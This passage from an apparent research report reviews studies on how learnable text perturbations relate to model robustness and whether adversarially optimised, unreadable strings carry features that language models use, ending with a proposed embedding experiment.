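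They then trained the same models normally and measured how much accuracy changed on perturbed test texts. Models were less robust to perturbations they could learn to detect from a few examples. Across four models and eight perturbations, the rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.643 on IMDB, −0.821 on Yelp reviews and −0.695 on Quora question pairs. Adding perturbed texts to the training data also helped most against these perturbations (correlations of 0.750 to 0.846).

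The finding is interesting because the models in the robustness test had never trained on the perturbations. Random labels ensure that the model learns to detect the perturbation and not some property of the reviews. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that learnability causes the lack of robustness. A perturbation that changes more of the input could be easier to detect and more damaging. For example, replacing letters with digits breaks many words into unfamiliar tokens, and it had the highest average learnability on IMDB. Comparing perturbations that change the same number of tokens would test this explanation.

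The result also doesn't show that a normally trained model represents the perturbation as a separate property, because the training in the third step may create the detector. The correlations do suggest that a model is sensitive to perturbations it can easily learn to detect.

### Features people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed images until a classifier gave the wrong label, attached this wrong label to each image, and trained a new classifier on the result. The images looked mislabelled to people, but the new classifier still did reasonably well on ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the label in real images, even though people don't notice them. Several of the methods in this report restrict perturbations to ones people can read, which assumes that unreadable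 ones reveal little about the model. If language models also use patterns that people don't notice, this restriction could hide part of what the models rely on.

The opposing view treats unreadable perturbations as artefacts. In the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation works because many tiny effects add up, which would happen even if the combination never occurred in real data. Such a perturbation is still evidence about the model, since the output depends on it, but it doesn't show a pattern that the model uses on ordinary inputs.

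Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this question on text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted some exclamation marks, and then used gradients to choose token replacements that made two small models more likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. The resulting strings look like fragments of code and several languages mixed together. They then asked five other models questions about the content of these strings. The table gives the average accuracy.

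| Questions about | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people and things | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Simple arithmetic stories | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The shuffled text is a useful control because the search starts from it. The optimised strings did much better, so the search had added something that carried over to models it hadn't used. Training gave similar results. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on 1,000 instructions with normal answers and tested it on a mixture of benchmarks. It scored 0.760 with the original instructions, 0.748 when optimised strings replaced them, 0.627 with random tokens and 0.631 with no instructions.

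The strings still contain many of the original words, however. The unreadable version of a sentence about the share price of "GoldMine Inc." includes "stock", "Inc." and "20%". Removing a token changed the model's final hidden state more when the token came from the original sentence, and Duan and colleagues conclude that the models pick out these keywords and work out their order. The results were much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search. The experiment shows that models can use text that people find unreadable, but much of what they use is ordinary words in a strange arrangement. It is weaker evidence for predictive features that people can't see.

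A closer equivalent of the image experiment would perturb the embeddings of reviews towards the wrong label, train a new classifier on the perturbed embeddings with that wrong label, and test it on ordinary reviews. The new classifier would need the same frozen embeddings as the one used to compute the perturbations, since a perturbation computed for one set of vectors doesn't apply to another. If the new classifier did well with unrestricted perturbations but not with perturbations built from directions to real words, the restriction would be removing features that matter for ordinary text.
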